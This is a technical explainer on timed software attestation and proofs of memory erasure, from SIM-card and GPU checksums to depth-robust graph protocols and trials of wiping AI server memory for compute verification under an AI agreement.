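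In *Assured Detection of Malware With Applications to Mobile Platforms*, Jakobsson and Johansson (2010) present the method as the first software-based attestation with provable security, though the proof is in a longer report. The method still assumes that the code is nearly optimal. They argue that this is realistic for such a simple loop, although it wouldn't be for software in general. The verifier also has to know the phone's hardware.

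Malware detection only requires forcing a hidden program out of RAM, because a program in flash isn't running and a trusted scan can look for it there. Proving that data was deleted requires more, because memory printing restores the old contents of RAM when it finishes. The timing therefore shows only that the data was not in RAM during the run. To show that the data had left the device, the verifier would also have to fill the flash.

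### A timer on the SIM card

A single read from flash costs the cheater about one microsecond. A message over the 3G mobile network typically took 80 milliseconds in one direction, so ordinary variation in the network could easily hide the difference. Jakobsson and Johansson therefore preferred to put the timer on the phone's SIM card, which has its own small processor and can store a key that malware on the phone cannot read. (Other researchers did later time checksums across office networks.)

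The verifier sends the seeds in encrypted form, and the SIM card decrypts them and passes them to the phone. While the SIM card waits for the phone's next intermediate result, it increments a counter in a loop, and it records the count when the result arrives. At the end it authenticates the list of results and counts and sends it to the verifier. Network delays then don't affect the timing, because the verifier no longer times its own messages. Programs on standard SIM cards stop running between an answer and the next command, so the method needed modified cards or a proprietary card operating system. Jakobsson and Stewart, in *Mobile Malware*, suggest the phone's modem processor as another place for the timer.

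The honest program also has to read from flash, because the list of positions is stored there. Jakobsson and Johansson load the list one page at a time and time only the steps between loads, so the honest program never accesses flash during a timed interval.

The frequent new seeds also give some protection against accomplices, because a phone would have to forward each seed to the other machine and wait for the answer. This protection relied on the phone's slow radio, since the exchange took at least 14 milliseconds over Wi-Fi. Erasure protocols later used distance bounding in a similar way.

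Jakobsson and Johansson presented the approach again in *Practical and Secure Software-Based Attestation* at the LightSec workshop in 2011. Jakobsson's later *Secure Remote Attestation* moved the boundary, which had been between RAM and flash, to between the processor's second-level cache and the slower memory behind it. If a cheater keeps extra data, the cache overflows frequently and the checksum slows down.

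### An enclave that times a GPU

SAGE, a system by Ivanov and colleagues, applies timed attestation to the A100, an Nvidia GPU used for AI. It is designed to run confidential programs on a GPU even if an attacker controls the operating system. The timer is on the same server, in an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that the operating system cannot read or change. Messages between the processor and the GPU take about 500 nanoseconds to travel over the internal PCIe bus.

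The timing test relies on the GPU's registers being faster than its shared memory. Registers are small, fast stores that feed the arithmetic units, and shared memory is the next level of on-chip memory. The checksum program occupies all the GPU's processing units and every available register. An attacker who needs a register for something else has to move a value to shared memory, where access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of four. The checksum also covers the code that computes it, so changing the program makes the result wrong or late.

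In the basic test, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.4964 seconds, which would cause a false alarm in about 0.5% of runs of the unmodified program. They then lengthened the program from 428 instructions to 429 by adding one that does nothing. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds. The fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the threshold, so every run would have set off the alarm.

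That test left out one of the defences. To stop an attacker from running an altered copy of the program elsewhere in memory, SAGE makes the checksum program rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. A program can't directly refresh the GPU's instruction cache, so the checksum program has to be large enough to flush the cache by itself. With this defence, the GPU spent much of its time waiting for instructions and reached only 75% of its peak performance. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that this makes inserted instructions harder to detect, and they report no attack test for this version. Another version regained full performance but took 12.4 seconds, and the processor needed between 8 and 39 minutes to check the answer. The researchers think Nvidia could solve the problem with a small hardware change.

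Finding the fastest code is particularly hard on a GPU, because Nvidia publishes little about the instructions its chips actually run. Ivanov and colleagues had to decode the instruction format themselves. Their hand-made program ran about 230% faster than the same code translated by Nvidia's tools at the highest optimisation setting. A verifier who had trusted those tools would have set a deadline more than three times as long as the hand-made program needed.

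SAGE also covers very little memory. Its checksum runs over 524,288 bytes, while an A100 has tens of gigabytes of main memory. A GPU test from 2026 addresses this gap by timing access to main memory itself. Even within SAGE's small area, coverage depends on how many random reads the program makes. Ivanov and colleagues call the chance of missing a given location negligible, but the formula they print gives about 15%. The chance is negligible if each of the 216 groups of threads makes its own random read in every iteration, as the design suggests.

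Other parts of the design matter more to a verifier who distrusts the operator. SAGE's security depends on the GPU's driver and runtime software, which run outside the enclave, where the operator could replace them. The design must also prevent other GPUs from helping with the computation. For GPUs in the same server, Ivanov and colleagues propose securing them one after another, starting with the fastest. To rule out help from a GPU in another server, they propose making the run so short that the network delay exceeds the timing tolerance. In the tested run, however, the alarm allows 2.3 milliseconds above the average, while a message to the next rack and back may take ten microseconds, so an identical GPU there could do the work in time.

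### A microcontroller wired to the device

Doku and Dinda's TrustCheckpoints puts the timer outside the device. They tested it on a RockPro64, a single-board computer, with a Raspberry Pi Pico microcontroller as the timer, connected by a short serial cable. The timing distinguishes 192 kilobytes of fast memory on the processor chip (SRAM) from the slower main memory (DRAM) on other chips. The device first restores its software to a known state, then proves that the SRAM holds only that state.

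To address the problem of faster code, Doku and Dinda use a checksum with a proven minimum cost. Let $v_0,\dots,v_d$ be the words in memory and $s_0,\dots,s_d$ be numbers that the device derives from $k$ random values sent by the verifier. The device computes

$$H = \sum_{i=0}^{d} (v_i \oplus s_i)\,x^i \bmod p$$

for a random $x$ and a prime $p$. Gligor and Woo proved in 2019 that, on a detailed model of a processor, any program that returns the right value needs at least $k+22$ words of working memory and $(6k-4)\cdot 6d$ clock cycles, except with probability at most $3/p$. This result does not depend on the attacker's computing power or on any unproven assumption in cryptography.

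A real processor may not match the model, and the prototype does more than evaluate the formula. Its 500 passes over the SRAM took 9.59 seconds, or about 780 nanoseconds for each eight-byte word. A memory read, an XOR and a multiplication should take only a small part of that. The device presumably uses some of the remaining time to calculate the shuffled order in which it reads the words. The formula doesn't include that order, so the theorem doesn't rule out a faster way to calculate the order.

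In the attack test, the device moved a single word to slower memory and back in each pass, which is about the least a hidden program would need to move. This made the run about 4,000 microseconds longer when the slower memory was DRAM, and about 1,000 microseconds longer when it was memory-mapped input and output registers, which are faster than DRAM. Honest runs had a standard deviation of 185 microseconds, so both differences were clear. Two of the three statistical tests made no errors, and the third raised a false alarm in 9% of honest runs in the comparison with the register attack. However, Doku and Dinda ran each case only 50 times, and a method that makes no errors in 50 runs could still have an error rate of several per cent.

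Doku and Dinda needed many passes because cheating adds an average of only eight microseconds per pass in the DRAM case and two in the other, while the serial link has several microseconds of jitter. The cheater's delay grows with each pass, but the link adds its jitter only once per run. A long run therefore makes the delay easier to distinguish from the link's jitter, although it doesn't help against a clock that drifts. To reduce the drift, they fix the processor's speed, switch off interrupts and recommend cooling. For a practical system, they call for a link with jitter below one microsecond, and ideally a few nanoseconds, which would allow far fewer passes.

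They also claim that the shuffled order defeats a cheater who compresses the memory. This seems too strong, since a block of zeros contains zeros whatever order the device reads it in. Their other remedy, filling unused memory with random values, is more convincing, and an erasure protocol would do it anyway.

One pass over the board's full four gigabytes of DRAM took nearly 29 minutes. For regular use, Doku and Dinda recommend first using the timed check to establish that the code in the SRAM is genuine, then having that code hash the saved software in DRAM and set all unused DRAM to zero. This avoids a timed check of the DRAM, but it works only if nothing else can write to the DRAM in the meantime. Network cards, storage controllers and GPUs can all write to memory without involving the processor, so the verifier has to disable each of them or know that it is trustworthy. This is much easier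 on a single-board computer than on an AI server.

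## Erasure proofs that hold when the device has distant help

Short timed rounds leave an accomplice little time to answer a challenge, but it can still help between rounds. It might study the challenges so far and send the prover the data needed for the next one. A 2019 erasure protocol allowed for outside help during the run but did not account for this.

### The 2019 protocol and its flaw

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* introduced the "distant attacker". This attacker can read, block, alter and inject any message on the network, and a dishonest prover may share all its secrets with it, but it must stay at least a distance $\delta$ from the verifier. Some such restriction is necessary, because Trujillo-Rasua proved that no protocol works if $\delta = 0$. In the proof, an accomplice is in the same place as the dishonest prover. The prover gives the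 accomplice its keys, and the accomplice sends and receives every message in the prover's place, at the same times. The verifier observes a normal run and accepts it, although the prover has stored nothing.

A secret key in the device doesn't help, since a dishonest prover can give the key to an accomplice. Trujillo-Rasua showed this with a version of SPEED in which the device and the verifier share a key. An accomplice with the key carries out the whole exchange and calculates the MAC that a wiped device would send. One such machine could answer for many devices that have erased nothing.

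Trujillo-Rasua's own protocol therefore adds a deadline. The prover and the verifier exchange random numbers $N_P$ and $N_V$, and the verifier authenticates itself with a MAC so that strangers cannot order a wipe. The verifier then starts a clock and sends a fresh challenge $C$. The prover must return $h(k, N_P, N_V, C)$, a hash of the shared key $k$, the two random numbers and the challenge. If signals travel at speed $v$, an answer that arrives within the deadline $\Delta$ must have come from less than $v\Delta/2$ away. If $\delta \ge v\Delta/2$, no accomplice is that close, so the prover must have sent the answer itself. Trujillo-Rasua checked the logic with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks.

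The proof establishes that the prover held the answer, but it does not account for the answer's size. The answer would have to be as large as the memory to show that the prover had filled it, and no device could send that much before a short deadline. The practical version therefore spreads the check over many one-bit answers. The prover calculates a binary tree from the key and the random numbers, with a one-bit label at every point. Each challenge is also one bit, which determines whether the prover moves to the left or right branch. The prover then returns the label there. The next move from the lowest level leads back to the top. A tree of depth 12 has 8,191 points and fills about one kilobyte.

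A prover could delete one of the eight branches on the third level and hope that the challenges never lead there. It would then have about a 7/8 chance of escaping detection on each descent through the tree. Trujillo-Rasua calculated that the chance is 58% over four descents, which take 48 rounds, and 0.02% over 64 descents, which take 768. Distance-bounding protocols usually need only about 48 rounds. The analysis left open whether another cheating strategy could have a higher chance of success.

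Bursuc and colleagues, who include Trujillo-Rasua, later found that a distant accomplice could help the prover cheat. Each challenge narrows the set of labels the prover might need next, so it can discard the rest. In the extreme case, an accomplice that holds the whole tree sends the prover two labels before each round, one for each possible challenge. The prover can then answer immediately using two bits of memory, however large the tree is. Even if the accomplice's help took ten rounds to arrive, the prover would need to store only the next ten levels of the tree, or about 256 bytes. Bursuc and colleagues explain that the earlier analysis missed the attack because it used a symbolic model, which cannot represent how much data a cheater stores or how likely it is to succeed.

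A simpler problem is that the labels all come from a short key and two random numbers, so a prover that keeps those can recalculate a label when it needs one. The 2019 analysis covers only provers that delete part of the tree, so it does not address this case.

### Fill, timed rounds, check

The 2024 protocols avoid the tree's main weakness because the verifier can request any block of the fill in each challenge, regardless of earlier challenges. As before, the memory has $m$ blocks of $w$ bits, and the verifier runs $r$ rounds with a deadline $\Delta$.

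The prover first fills its memory, without a deadline, using either random data or a short seed from the verifier. In the timed rounds, it only looks up a block and sends it, so an honest answer takes almost no computing. But in the graph protocol of Karvelas and Kiayias, the prover calculates labels after it receives the challenge, which would make an honest prover too slow for a tight deadline. After the last round, the verifier checks that every answer was correct and on time. It doesn't need a shared key to do this.

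### A game against two cheaters

Bursuc and colleagues define security through a game in which two cheaters cooperate. The distant one, $A_0$, is the accomplice, and it has unlimited memory and computing power. The local one, $A_1$, is the dishonest prover. A round has three steps:

1. $A_0$, which knows the complete fill and all earlier challenges, writes up to $M$ bits of its choice into the prover's memory.
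2. The verifier picks a challenge at random.
3. $A_1$ answers, using only those $M$ bits, the challenge and at most $q$ evaluations of the hash function.

The cheaters win if all $r$ answers are correct. To hide $y$ bits of old data on the device, they must win with $M = mw - y$. The less likely they are to do this, the more secure the protocol is.

The rules favor the cheaters in some ways. The $M$ bits do not include $A_1$'s program or the working space it uses during a round, and the accomplice may replace all $M$ bits before each challenge. A similar game exists for proofs of space, in which a storage provider shows that it has set aside a certain amount of disk, but there the accomplice must stop helping once the challenges begin.

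As in the example with eight blocks, changing the contents between rounds doesn't help the cheaters, because the challenges are independent. If $A_1$ can answer a fraction $p$ of the possible challenges with the best contents, the cheaters pass $r$ rounds with probability $p^r$, so it is enough to bound $p$ for a single round. This argument would fail for the 2019 tree, where the best contents depend on the path so far.

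### When the verifier sends random data

No prover can recalculate random bits, so this protocol's result holds for unlimited $q$, and the deadline only has to be short enough to rule out help from the distant accomplice.

The bound in the example with eight blocks relied on the cheater getting at least one block wrong. A cheater that hides a lot of data must get many blocks wrong, and Bursuc and colleagues proved a second bound that takes this into account. Any given memory contents lead to one list of $m$ answers. Fewer than $2^m \cdot 2^{ew}$ fills differ from that list in at most $e$ blocks, because there are at most $2^m$ ways to choose the wrong blocks and $2^{ew}$ ways to fill them. The cheater has $2^{mw-y}$ possible memory contents. To cover most of the $2^{mw}$ possible fills with at most $e$ errors each, it needs $m + ew$ to be at least about $y$, so $e$ must be at least about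 $(y-m)/w$. The exact result, for $y \ge m+w$, is

$$\Pr[\text{cheaters win}] \le \left(1-\frac{e}{m}\right)^r + \frac{m(m+1)}{2^w}, \qquad e = \left\lceil \frac{y-m-w+1}{w} \right\rceil .$$

A cheater that simply dropped blocks would lose $y/w$ of them. The bound allows for a cheater that does better than this by one bit per block and about one further block. With 256-bit blocks in a large memory, that is about 0.4% of the total, so no clever encoding can help the cheater much.

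### When the prover calculates the fill

The second protocol saves the traffic. The verifier sends a short seed that selects a hash function $h$, and the prover calculates labels on a graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows. If arrows lead to point $v$ from points $v_1,\dots,v_d$, its label is

$$\ell(v) = h\big(v,\ \ell(v_1),\ \dots,\ \ell(v_d)\big).$$

The prover keeps the labels of $m$ chosen points as the fill and discards the others. In each challenge, the verifier names one of these $m$ points.

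The pattern of arrows determines how easily a cheater can rebuild what it has thrown away. With no arrows, it can rebuild any missing label with one hash. A single long chain is hardly better, because a cheater could free 90% of the memory by keeping only every tenth label and still rebuild any of the others in at most nine hashes.

Bursuc and colleagues therefore require a depth-robust graph, which they define using two numbers, $m$ and $\gamma$. Suppose a cheater keeps the labels of any $k$ points in the graph, where $k$ is less than $m$, possibly including labels that an honest prover would have discarded. For at least $m-k$ of the $m$ possible challenges, a path of at least $\gamma$ missing labels must still lead to and include the requested one. Each label on the path is an input to the next, so the cheater has to calculate them in order.

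Older definitions of depth-robustness require only one long path to survive. That isn't enough if the verifier asks for a single label in each round, because a random challenge would usually miss the one label that is hard to rebuild.

The honest prover must also be able to calculate the labels "in place", using hardly more memory than the final $m$ labels take up. Otherwise it would need spare memory during the calculation, and that memory would be free again when the challenges began. Existing proofs of space have this problem because, according to Bursuc and colleagues, they need memory on the order of $m \log m$ to prove that $m$ blocks are in use. The extra memory doesn't matter to someone renting out disk space, but in an erasure protocol it could hold hidden data.

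### A graph that needs no spare memory

No published graph met both requirements, so Bursuc and colleagues designed one based on Schnitger's 1983 construction. The design is recursive, with two copies of a smaller graph forming the left and right halves and networks called butterflies connecting them. In each step of a butterfly, two new labels depend on the same two old labels. The prover needs only a few blocks of working space because it can calculate the new pair and write it over the old one.

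A butterfly network can also connect any set of its inputs to any equally large set of its outputs, in any pairing, by paths that share no points. A cheater therefore gains nothing by keeping labels from the middle of a network instead of from its two ends, so the proof needs to cover fewer kinds of cheating.

When $m$ is a power of two, the graph has a sequence of $2m$ "base" points, and the prover stores the labels of the last $m$. Bursuc and colleagues proved that if a cheater keeps only $k < m$ labels, some path avoids all of them and still passes through at least $2m-k$ base points. The last $m-k$ of these must belong to the stored half, because the other half has only $m$ base points. Each of them comes after at least $m$ other base points on the path. This gives $\gamma = m$, so rebuilding a missing label takes at least as many hashes as the memory has blocks. For other memory sizes,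 the prover combines two copies of the graph, and $\gamma$ is at least $m/2$.

With $m = 2^k$ blocks, the prover has to calculate

$$(k^2+k+3)\cdot 2^{k+1} - 2$$

hashes. For a fill of 256 labels this is 38,398, slightly more than the 32,896 of the pyramid of Dziembowski and colleagues. The advantage appears in larger memories. Eight gigabytes would take about $4.4 \times 10^{11}$ hashes, or seven minutes at a billion per second, where the pyramid would take more than a year.

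The extended version of the paper adds a lighter graph, on the grounds that a prover has time for only a few hashes during a round, so a path as long as the whole memory is longer than necessary. The lighter graph divides the fill into groups of 16 labels, each with its own small graph and $\gamma = 16$. It takes about 46 hashes per label at any size, which would cut the seven minutes to 12 seconds. The bound on cheating stays the same, provided that a cheater cannot calculate 16 hashes in time.

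### Why a cheater cannot answer for labels it did not store

For any cheaters with $q < \gamma$, Bursuc and colleagues proved that

$$\Pr[\text{cheaters win}] \le \left(\frac{M'}{m}\right)^r + 2^{-w_0}.$$

Here $M'$ is roughly the number of labels that fit into $M$ bits. Its exact value depends on what the cheaters may do. If the prover never guesses, either at an input to the hash function or at an answer, then $w_0 = w$ and $M' = \lceil M/w \rceil$. For arbitrary cheaters,

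$$w_0 = w - \log_2 m - \log_2 q, \qquad M' = \lceil M/w_0 \rceil .$$

The proof begins with a thought experiment in which the dishonest prover runs once for every possible challenge, all in parallel, with each run starting from the contents that the accomplice has written into its memory. In its calls to the hash function, the prover will sometimes use a label that none of the runs has calculated yet. That label must have come from the stored contents. Bursuc and colleagues call such points "blue".

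If a challenge is for a label that isn't blue, the prover must first calculate every other label on any path of non-blue points leading to it, and then the label itself. If there are $b$ blue points, depth-robustness guarantees that at least $m-b$ of the possible challenges have such a path of length $\gamma$ or more. The prover can make only $q < \gamma$ calls, so it fails on all of these challenges. It therefore passes a round with probability at most $b/m$.

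It remains to show that $M$ bits cannot contain many more than $M/w$ blue labels, even if the cheaters compress them or mix them together. The proof treats $h$ as a table of completely random values, and almost no such table can be compressed by much. If $M$ bits of memory did yield many more than $M/w$ blue labels, one could delete those labels from the table and store the $M$ bits instead. To recover the table, one would run the dishonest prover on the $M$ bits and read the missing labels from its calls. This new description would be at least $w$ bits shorter than the table. At most a fraction $2^{-w}$ of all random tables can be shortened that much, and this fraction is the last term of the bound.

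A prover that guesses makes the reconstruction harder, because some of its calls contain nonsense instead of real labels. The description must then include a pointer to the right call for each blue label. With $m$ parallel runs of up to $q$ calls each, a pointer takes $\log_2 m + \log_2 q$ bits. Replacing a label with a pointer therefore saves only $w_0$ bits, which weakens the bound.

Earlier work on similar protocols often avoided the problem by assuming that cheaters store whole labels, or simple combinations such as the XOR of several. Some researchers conjectured that such cheaters do almost as well as any others, but Bursuc and colleagues report that the conjectures turned out to be false. Their assumption is milder, since cheaters may process and store the labels in any way. They call it "restricted, yet plausible" and leave the gap between the two bounds to future work. For cheaters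 that never guess, the bound is nearly exact, because a prover that stores $M/w$ of the labels achieves it.

The theorem counts all hash calls, including those made at the same time. A prover with many processors could therefore exceed the limit on $q$, even though extra processors don't help it follow a path any faster. The argument about paths depends only on the order of the calls, so a limit on consecutive steps could probably replace the condition $q < \gamma$. The total number of calls would still affect the length of the pointers.

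### A device with 100 kilobytes

In the paper's example, a device has 100 kilobytes of memory, or 3,200 blocks of 256 bits. The verifier wants to detect 6 kilobytes of hidden malware, with at most a one in a thousand chance of missing it. The cheaters have 94 kilobytes left, enough for 3,008 labels. If they never guess, they pass each round with probability at most $3008/3200 = 0.94$, so the verifier needs 112 rounds. Bursuc and colleagues also give 112, but their printed value of $M$, 778,240 bits, is 95 kilobytes, which leaves only 5 kilobytes for the malware. That raises the limit on the probability per round to 0.95, so the verifier needs 135 rounds.

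The result is much weaker for cheaters that may guess. A pointer takes 11.6 bits plus $\log_2 q$. If the prover can make only one hash call per round, the verifier needs 458 rounds to detect 6 kilobytes. At 13 calls, $M'$ reaches 3,200 and the bound no longer excludes anything. The theorem still formally allows up to 2,047 calls, because $\gamma$ is 2,048 for this memory. At 2,047 calls, the general bound does not guarantee detection of less than about 9 kilobytes.

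Longer labels largely solve this, because the length of a pointer hardly depends on the length of a label. With 512-bit labels, the memory has 1,600 blocks and $\gamma$ is 1,024. The pointers take up about 4% of each label, compared with almost 9% of a 256-bit label at the largest permitted $q$. The table gives the number of rounds each bound requires to limit the chance of successful cheating to one in a thousand.

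| Fill | Cheaters | Rounds to detect 6 KB | Rounds to detect 5 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, 256-bit blocks | any | 121 | 147 |
| Graph, 256-bit labels | never guess | 112 | 135 |
| Graph, 256-bit labels | any, 1 hash call per round | 458 | 1,471 |
| Graph, 256-bit labels | any, 13 or more calls | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Graph, 512-bit labels | any, up to 1,023 calls | 342 | 688 |

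The random fill needs slightly more rounds than the graph needs against cheaters that never guess, but its guarantee covers all cheaters and doesn't depend on any property of a hash function. On a device this small, it may be worth sending 100 kilobytes to get this guarantee.

Here too, the fill doesn't cover the program that runs the protocol. Bursuc and colleagues' prototype took up 3.4 kilobytes, including the working space for labels, which is more than half the size of the malware in the example.

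### What the deadline must exclude

The rules of the game give the accomplice no turn between the challenge and the answer, so the theorem cannot show that a real accomplice would be too slow to help. Bursuc and colleagues leave it to whoever installs the system to choose a $\Delta$ that makes a real accomplice too slow. They did not measure the speed of the timed rounds themselves, but estimated from other researchers' work on Bluetooth distance measurement that 128 rounds would take about ten seconds, or 78 milliseconds each.

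*Analysis of Security Protocols with Security Properties Based on Distance*, a doctoral thesis by Gil Pons (2024), reports average round times over Bluetooth of 65 to 103 milliseconds, depending on the device and the version of the protocol, with the verifier about one metre from the device. A radio signal can travel 13,500 kilometres and back in 90 milliseconds. If the verifier relied only on the speed of light, it would have to know that no accomplice was within that distance, which is more than the diameter of the Earth.

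Getting help from a real accomplice would take longer than light needs to cover the distance, and the help would have to fit into the time the deadline allows beyond the fastest possible answer. But that margin has to be large if honest response times vary a lot. On the CC2652, the fastest of the three devices, the average time per round for the lighter graph was 90 milliseconds with some hash functions and 103 with another, even though looking up a stored label involves no hashing. A deadline that accepted both would leave a cheater at least 13 milliseconds. Jakobsson and Johansson put the time to fetch data from another machine over local Wi-Fi at 14 milliseconds, and a cable would be faster.

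A margin of that size could also violate the condition $q < \gamma$. The CC2652 took 2.1 seconds to calculate an 8-kilobyte fill with its SHA-256 circuit. By the formula above, this fill takes 38,398 hashes, so the chip computed about 18 per millisecond. The fill has 256 labels and $\gamma$ is 256, so the chip could rebuild a missing label in as little as 14 milliseconds. For the lighter graph, 16 hashes would take less than one millisecond. If a cheater could bypass the delays in the device's Bluetooth software and use the full 90 milliseconds, it could compute about 1,600 hashes.

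Slower chips did better in this respect. The F5529 took 26.6 seconds to fill 2 kilobytes with BLAKE3, or about 14 hashes per 67-millisecond round. The fill has 64 labels, so even a cheater who hashed for the whole round would fall well short of $\gamma$. With the lighter graph, where $\gamma$ is 16, the cheater would fall just short. Both results assume that the cheater hashes no faster than Gil Pons's own program. The random fill can't be recomputed, but an accomplice could still help the device cheat.

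The deadline also has to be loose enough for honest provers to meet reliably. One late answer fails the whole run, so an honest device that is late once in a thousand rounds would fail about 11% of 112-round runs. The verifier could repeat failed runs or forgive a few late answers, but either would give cheaters extra chances, which the bounds above do not account for.

A better link would help with all of these problems. Traditional distance-bounding protocols exchange single bits to measure time precisely, whereas these erasure protocols send whole blocks. Bursuc and colleagues point to contactless payment cards, which already time messages of 32 bits. They also cite a study that found the timed exchange of longer messages feasible if attackers use only ordinary commercial hardware, but an operator of AI servers might not keep to such hardware. Over radio, each microsecond between the fastest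 honest answer and the deadline lets a cheater consult an accomplice up to 150 metres further away.

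## Wiping the memory of an AI server

An AI server has much faster links than a sensor on Bluetooth, but it has far more memory to fill, spread over several kinds of chip and disk. In 2026 Amodo Design tested the graph protocol of Bursuc and colleagues on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and on a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs. samdorey's post reports these tests and extrapolates from them to the larger GB200.

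The wipes are meant to be part of a larger system for checking an AI agreement between rival states, which Cankaya describes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Network taps would record hashes of everything the servers send and receive, and the verifier would later have random samples of the work recomputed. Memory wiping is one of several additional defences against evasion. After a wipe, a server can't build on results left over from undeclared work. This only helps if the operator repeats the wipe regularly, so samdorey wants it to take minutes, not hours or days.

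### Getting access to the memory

An ordinary program never handles physical memory directly. The operating system gives it virtual addresses, and a circuit in the processor translates these into physical ones in blocks called pages. The virtual memory can be larger than the RAM, because when the RAM is full, the operating system moves some pages to disk and brings them back when a program needs them. So a program that appears to have filled the RAM may have filled part of the disk instead.

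Linux has a file, `/dev/mem`, that represents the physical memory. Most standard versions of Linux disable it because malware could abuse it. Amodo Design could enable it by building the system from source, but Linux would still pause the erasing program, move its pages to disk or shut it down to get memory back. samdorey concluded that the program has to run as part of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, where it can switch off paging for its own memory. Even there, it crashes the machine if it takes memory that the kernel needs.

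These are mainly problems for an honest operator. The verifier doesn't have to trust the operating system, because a machine that reserves too much memory can't store the whole fill and will fail some challenges. But an honest operator's machine would also fail if its software needed more memory than the verifier had allowed for. Amodo Design therefore starts the machine with a system containing only what the wipe needs, and the operator reinstalls the full system afterwards.

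The fill also has to cover all storage at once, or a cheater could preserve its data by moving it to parts that aren't filled. For a single machine, samdorey proposes filling all the memory and disks before the first challenge, then challenging them in random order. Each compute tray in a rack is a separate server, and the same problem arises between trays because the verifier may not be able to see what they send each other.

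With the deadline of one millisecond that samdorey assumes, it is particularly risky to leave out the disks. A solid-state drive typically returns a block in about a tenth of a millisecond. A cheater with free disk space could store the fill for the RAM there, leave the model's weights in RAM and still answer in time. A wipe of RAM and GPU memory alone is therefore convincing only if the disks are also full or the verifier knows that they are disconnected. (A millisecond is also long enough to fetch a block from a neighbouring server, which the graph does nothing to prevent.)

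### A trial on a Raspberry Pi

The Raspberry Pi had 2 gigabytes of RAM and an attached solid-state drive. Amodo Design removed as much as it could from the operating system, including the display drivers, and followed the program's progress over a serial cable. The Pi loaded its operating system over the network, so the engineers could change it in one place and restart. The erasing program was written in C and built into the kernel. It shared its graph and hash code with the verifier's program so that both would calculate the same labels.

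The hardest part was working out which memory the program could safely overwrite. A mistake could make Linux kill the program or crash the whole machine. The first working version was slow, but it overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the RAM and the entire attached drive. Up to 5% of the RAM was not overwritten. The same amount would be a tiny fraction of a large server's memory, because the size of an operating system depends little on how much memory the machine has.

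The engineers then improved the program by splitting the graph among the processor's cores, using instructions that perform the same operation on several values at once, and saving working memory. To calculate a label, the program needs the label's number and a record of which other labels go into it. It now writes this information where the label will go, and the finished label overwrites it.

### Sending the fill or calculating it

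Amodo Design had to choose between sending random data to the machine and having the machine calculate its own fill. samdorey rejected sending because filling a rack would take two to three hours, an estimate that assumes the whole rack shares one link of 400 gigabits per second. If each tray had its own link of that speed, sending 2 terabytes, a little more than the RAM and GPU memory of a GB200 tray, would take 40 seconds. Calculating the fill takes far longer, as the next figures show. Sending would save less time on the disks, since a slow drive limits the speed wherever the data comes from.

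samdorey also didn't want the verifier to have to store as much data as the prover. Sending the fill doesn't require that either. The verifier can generate the data from a secret key with a cipher and later regenerate only the blocks it asks for. The prover can't do the same without the key. This fill is not truly random, but nobody knows a practical way to distinguish the output of a good cipher from random data. The cost is that the verifier needs its own machine on a fast link inside the data centre. An operator worried about espionage might object to that, although nearly all the data would flow from the verifier to the operator.

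### From 61 hours to 43 minutes

Amodo Design chose to have the prover calculate the fill, which consists of 32-byte labels. A 130 GiB memory holds about 4.4 billion of them. The prover has to calculate many more, because it may keep only the labels that would be hard to rebuild. samdorey calls the discarded labels "scaffolding".

For a single graph covering all 130 GiB, the prover has to calculate $9.1\times10^{12}$ labels, or 2,084 for each one it keeps. The formula of Bursuc and colleagues gives nearly the same number, 2,118, for a graph with $2^{32}$ stored labels. Amodo Design measured a speed of 40.9 million hashes per second on an AMD server processor, so the fill would take

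$$t = \frac{9.1\times10^{12}}{40.9\times10^{6}} \approx 2.2\times10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 61 \text{ hours}.$$

The first version of the post gave the wrong wipe times because its calculation left out part of the requirement that only hard-to-rebuild labels count as fill. Without that requirement, a prover could keep every label it calculated, and filling the same memory would take only 4.4 billion hashes, or less than two minutes at the same speed. All the figures here come from the corrected post.

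A graph covering the whole memory is more than the verifier needs, because a cheater has only until the deadline to rebuild a label. samdorey assumes an RTT of one millisecond and lets the cheater spend all of it on hashing:

$$q = 40.9\times10^{6}\times10^{-3} = 40{,}900 \text{ hashes}.$$

The path length $\gamma$, the smallest number of hashes that can rebuild a missing label, has to be larger than this. In this type of graph, $\gamma$ is a power of two and equals the number of stored labels, so the smallest suitable value is $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A graph with that many stored labels fills only 2 MiB, so Amodo Design divides the memory into 2 MiB pieces, about 66,600 for 130 GiB, and gives each its own graph.

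By the formula, using smaller graphs means the prover calculates only 550 labels for each one it keeps, which would reduce the 61 hours to about 16. The processor's 32 cores can also work on different pieces at the same time. If every core kept up the measured speed, they would fill the 130 GiB in about 31 minutes. The GPU fills its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) using graphs with a path length of 32,768, and several of its threads work on each graph together.

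Amodo Design tested these settings on its own hardware and scaled the times up to the memory sizes of a GB200 tray. It estimated that wiping all the volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. The real time could be shorter or longer, because the scaling adjusts only for the amount of memory, and a GB200 also has newer GPUs and different, Arm-based processors.

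The speed of 40.9 million hashes per second must be that of a single core. At that speed, 43 minutes of hashing would produce only 6 gigabytes of fill, a small part of what a tray holds. On this reading, the same formula gives the time to fill 130 GiB for other deadlines, with 32 cores sharing the work equally:

| Deadline | Hashes one core can compute | Path length | Labels calculated per label kept | Time to fill 130 GiB |
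|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 409 | 512 | 186 | 10 minutes |
| 1 millisecond | 40,900 | 65,536 | 550 | 31 minutes |
| 10 milliseconds | 409,000 | 524,288 | 766 | 43 minutes |
| none (one graph) | unlimited | about 4 billion | 2,084 | 1 hour 56 minutes |

The last row still assumes that a cheater cannot compute four billion sequential hashes before it answers. Making the deadline a thousand times longer, from 10 microseconds to 10 milliseconds, makes the fill only about four times as slow, so a verifier worried only about recomputation can use a loose deadline. samdorey expects one millisecond to be a safe overestimate of the RTT, since network switches in modern data centres add only microseconds. A shorter measured RTT would allow smaller graphs and a faster wipe.

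### How much the hash budget protects

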